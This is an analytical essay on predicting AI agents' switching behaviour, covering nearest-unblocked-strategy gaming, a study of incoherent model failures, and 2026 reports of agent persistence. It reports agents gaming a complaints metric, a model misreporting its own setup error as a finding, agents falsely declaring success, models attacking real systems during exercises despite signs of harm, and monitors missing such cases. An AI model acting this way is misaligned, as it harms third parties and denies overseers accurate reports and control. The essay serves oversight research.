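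Suppose an agent tries the routes it knows to a goal one after another until one works, and each route has an even chance of working. If it knows only one route, it succeeds half the time, and an observer can predict which route it will try. If it knows ten, it succeeds 99.9% of the time, but an observer who doesn't know the order in which it will try them has only about a one-in-ten chance of predicting which route it will succeed by.

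This matters to anyone who tries to control an agent by forbidding particular strategies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI alignment, calls the difficulty the *nearest unblocked strategy*. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains that if an agent ranks option X highest, and its designers add a penalty that they think covers everything bad about X, the next-best option may be the one most similar to X that escapes the penalty. Its example is an AI that aims to produce human happiness, whose designers patch each problem as it appears.

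For example, a company might tell an assistant program to reduce the number of open complaints. By that measure, closing complaints unread scores 100, closing them after an automatic reply scores 98, merging them into one scores 97, and solving the customers' problems scores 60. If the company forbids closing complaints unread, the program sends automatic replies before closing them. If the company forbids that too, the program merges complaints. It starts solving problems only after a third ban, and only if it can't find another trick the company didn't foresee.

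An observer can also use this idea to predict what an agent will switch to. After a ban, a searching agent will probably move to an allowed option that resembles the old one and scores nearly as well. But the prediction depends on the switching mechanism. If A were banned, the counting agent would switch to B even if B had little in common with A, because B is the only other method in its rule.

Nate Soares, another writer on AI alignment, argues in *Deep Deceptiveness* that general habits of thought, each useful by itself, can combine into strategies that nobody wanted. If he is right, forbidding strategies is even harder.

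The argument from capability applies only to agents that are strong compared with the obstacles they face. The outcome of a game between two grandmasters, for example, is hard to predict. The argument also assumes that the agent will keep going, but a capable agent may have good reason to stop. Suppose the updating agent gives up whenever another try isn't worth the effort. If success is worth the effort of 11 tries, B is always worth another try, so the agent continues until it succeeds. If success is worth only nine tries, B is never worth trying, so the agent gives up after nine failures with A and succeeds only 78% of the time. An observer who knew what the agent wanted, but not how much, could not tell these two cases apart in advance.

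### Failures that serve no goal

The chess comparison also assumes that capable agents consistently pursue a goal. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite possibility, that capable models fail by acting inconsistently, in ways that serve no goal. The title refers to a 2023 proposal by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently.

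They run a model many times on the same task and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model always fails in the same way and close to 1 if nearly all of its error is scatter.

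One of the formulas they use scores a wrong multiple-choice answer as 2 and a right one as 0. Applied to a single question, it gives these results:

| Behaviour over many runs | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the same wrong answer | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Is right half the time and otherwise gives that wrong answer | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Is right nine times in ten and otherwise gives that wrong answer | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

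Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually running each model at least 30 times per question. These models are all from 2025 and are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. The tasks included graduate-level science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. On all of them, the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more inconsistent its failures or answers were.

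Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so difficulty could explain why longer runs are more incoherent. The researchers split the runs on each science question at the median reasoning length, and the runs on each software repair at the median number of actions. The longer runs were still substantially more incoherent, although the two halves were about equally successful, so difficulty is not the whole explanation. Hägele and colleagues did not study the mechanism, but they point out that variance usually accumulates over a long run unless something corrects it. A long run also contains more points at which a small random difference could make an agent change its approach.

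Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions they became more scattered or stayed about the same, though that trend was noisy.

The researchers got a clearer result from an artificial task, in which they trained networks of different sizes to imitate an optimizer that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues take this to suggest that a network learns the right objective sooner than it learns to pursue that objective reliably over many steps. This offers limited reassurance about competent pursuit of a wrong goal, because the training examples all came from an optimizer with the correct objective. The networks had no plausible wrong objective to learn, unlike the agent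 that might learn to seek red things instead of doors.

Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several of o4-mini's answers to a question made its errors less incoherent, because variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers while bias stayed the same. If squared bias is 0.2 and variance is 0.8, averaging four answers cuts the variance to 0.2 and error-incoherence from 0.8 to 0.5. An agent that acts in the world often can't combine attempts this way, because it can't undo the first one. Larger reasoning budgets also reduced incoherence slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. The researchers think better backtracking and error correction probably explain this reduction. If so, a good switching mechanism makes an agent's results more predictable, even though each switch makes its route harder to predict.

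They conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their measurements support a narrower claim. Variance between runs shows that an observer can't tell which run will go wrong, but the agent may still be pursuing a goal in the runs that do. For example, a model that behaves well in 90% of runs and skillfully carries out the same harmful plan in the other 10% matches the last row of the table. Its error-incoherence is 0.9, even though each harmful run is coherent.

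Hägele and colleagues acknowledge another limit. Bias can arise because a model fails to meet its training objective or because that objective differs from what people intended, and they believe the second problem was negligible in their tasks. They worry that when designers do specify the wrong objective, this part of the bias will dominate as models become more capable. For example, a more capable version of the complaints program would more reliably close complaints unread.

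Error-incoherence also measures only an agent's results, not how it reaches them. Suppose the updating agent's estimate of the probability that A is sound is off by a random amount of up to 10 percentage points after each failure. The agent will leave A somewhere between the ninth and twelfth failures, varying from run to run, and still succeed every time. Its error-incoherence is undefined because it makes no errors, yet nobody could predict exactly when it will switch.

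The two views conflict less than they seem to. The chess argument concerns tasks well within an agent's ability, where it can take another route to its goal or recover from mistakes. The evidence for incoherence is strongest on long, hard tasks, where a model can do neither. Knowing an agent's goal is therefore likely to be more useful for predicting that it will succeed at a task within its ability than for predicting how it will fail at a long, hard one.

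### Persistence in current agents

Tests of stronger models in 2026 found agents that kept to an approach for poor reasons. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models relied on first attempts and reused existing ideas. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

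That preference could explain some of the reliance on first attempts. Suppose a draft is worth 60, and a fresh attempt would be worth 75 but would take effort worth 5. Starting again is better by 10. An agent that rates its draft at 80 will keep it, even though its rule for comparing the two options is correct. Nelson and Narens's students made a similar mistake when they stopped studying items they wrongly thought they knew.

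An earlier round of the same project produced a plainer case. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tested other models but set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. These failures gave GPT-6 Astra the evidence it needed to change course and fix its setup, but it presented them as a key finding about the models' abilities.

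Agents also abandon plans they should have kept. Trehan and Chopra (2026) had a chain of six language-model agents try to produce machine-learning papers without human help. Three of four attempts failed during implementation or evaluation, and the fourth produced a paper that a venue for AI-written research accepted. Under pressure, the agents drifted from their planned implementation. They also declared success despite obvious failures. An observer who assumed the agents were generally stubborn or generally flexible would have mispredicted one of these behaviors.

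Some of this may be changing. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game. To improve, they must have changed how they played. But a player can learn from finished games and still be slow to abandon a losing plan mid-game.

The most detailed evidence about a stopping point comes from failures in security testing. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its models broke into real computer systems during exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. Anthropic identified two recurring faults: the models discounted or misread evidence that the systems were real, and they were willing to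 do harm to complete the task.

To find out what would have stopped them, Anthropic restarted models partway through the recorded runs, in some cases with altered evidence. The results differed between models:

- Claude Mythos 5 mentioned possible harm more often when the signs of a real system were clearer, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- Claude Opus 4.7 had already recognized that its target was real. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack.
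- An internal research model had stopped by itself in the original run, once it realized that the system was real. In most of the reruns it continued.

The research model's case shows how little one observed switch can reveal. Someone who saw only the original run would have concluded that the model stops when it discovers the truth.

Mythos 5's case shows that an observer can know what evidence an agent has without knowing what it believes. Anthropic showed other copies of the model the same outputs one at a time, without the history of the task, and those copies were much more likely to recognize a real system. The network and the evidence were the same, so something in the history, perhaps the work the model had already put into the exercise, affected how it interpreted the evidence.

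Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned task. An observer who knew that task could have predicted that they would persist, but not how much contrary evidence it would take to stop them. Three models were given the same assignment in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to the real world, because the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

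The models' own explanations were a poor guide. Anthropic's first account, in July, relied on the models' written statements that they were in a simulation. Anthropic later said it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. One kind of automatic monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so written reasoning may not show every switch.

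### What to measure

To predict an agent, an observer should therefore record when it changes its behavior over many runs from the same starting point, then vary the payoffs, costs and evidence one at a time to see whether the switching point moves. This extends the earlier test of changing what a switch achieves. The table gives the results for three agents with methods A and B. The third agent calculates as the updating agent does but ignores outside hints.

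| Condition | Updating agent | Counting agent | Agent that ignores hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | Leaves A after 10 failures | After 3 | After 10 |
| Payoff: success is worth only nine tries, and giving up is possible | Gives up after 9 | After 3, for B | Gives up after 9 |
| Cost: each try at B takes twice the effort | After 15 | After 3 | After 15 |
| Evidence: before starting, the agent gets a hint that is twice as likely if A is unsound | After 7 | After 3 | After 10 |

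Only the hint separates the updating agent from the agent that ignores hints; the original task alone would not, nor would a change in payoff or cost. Until the evidence became overwhelming, Mythos 5 resembled the agent that ignores hints, so it also helps to vary the strength of the evidence to find the level at which the agent responds.

Random variation makes these comparisons harder with real models. If a model stops about half the time and an observer runs each version 30 times, a difference of up to about 25 percentage points between two versions could easily be chance. With 400 runs of each, the margin falls to about 7 points. The agent must also be able to learn of the change and act on it. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had tried and failed to abort its task. An observer who counted only completed switches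 would have missed that attempt.

If the switching point moves as it would in an agent that maximizes expected value, the observer can predict the agent in new conditions from its goal, options and beliefs. If it moves with payoffs and costs but hardly at all with evidence, the observer can predict the agent well from its goal until the agent's assumptions are wrong. If it doesn't move at all, the observer can predict the agent best from the switching point. For example, an observer who has seen the counting agent leave A after three failures under all four conditions can predict its next switch without knowing its goal.
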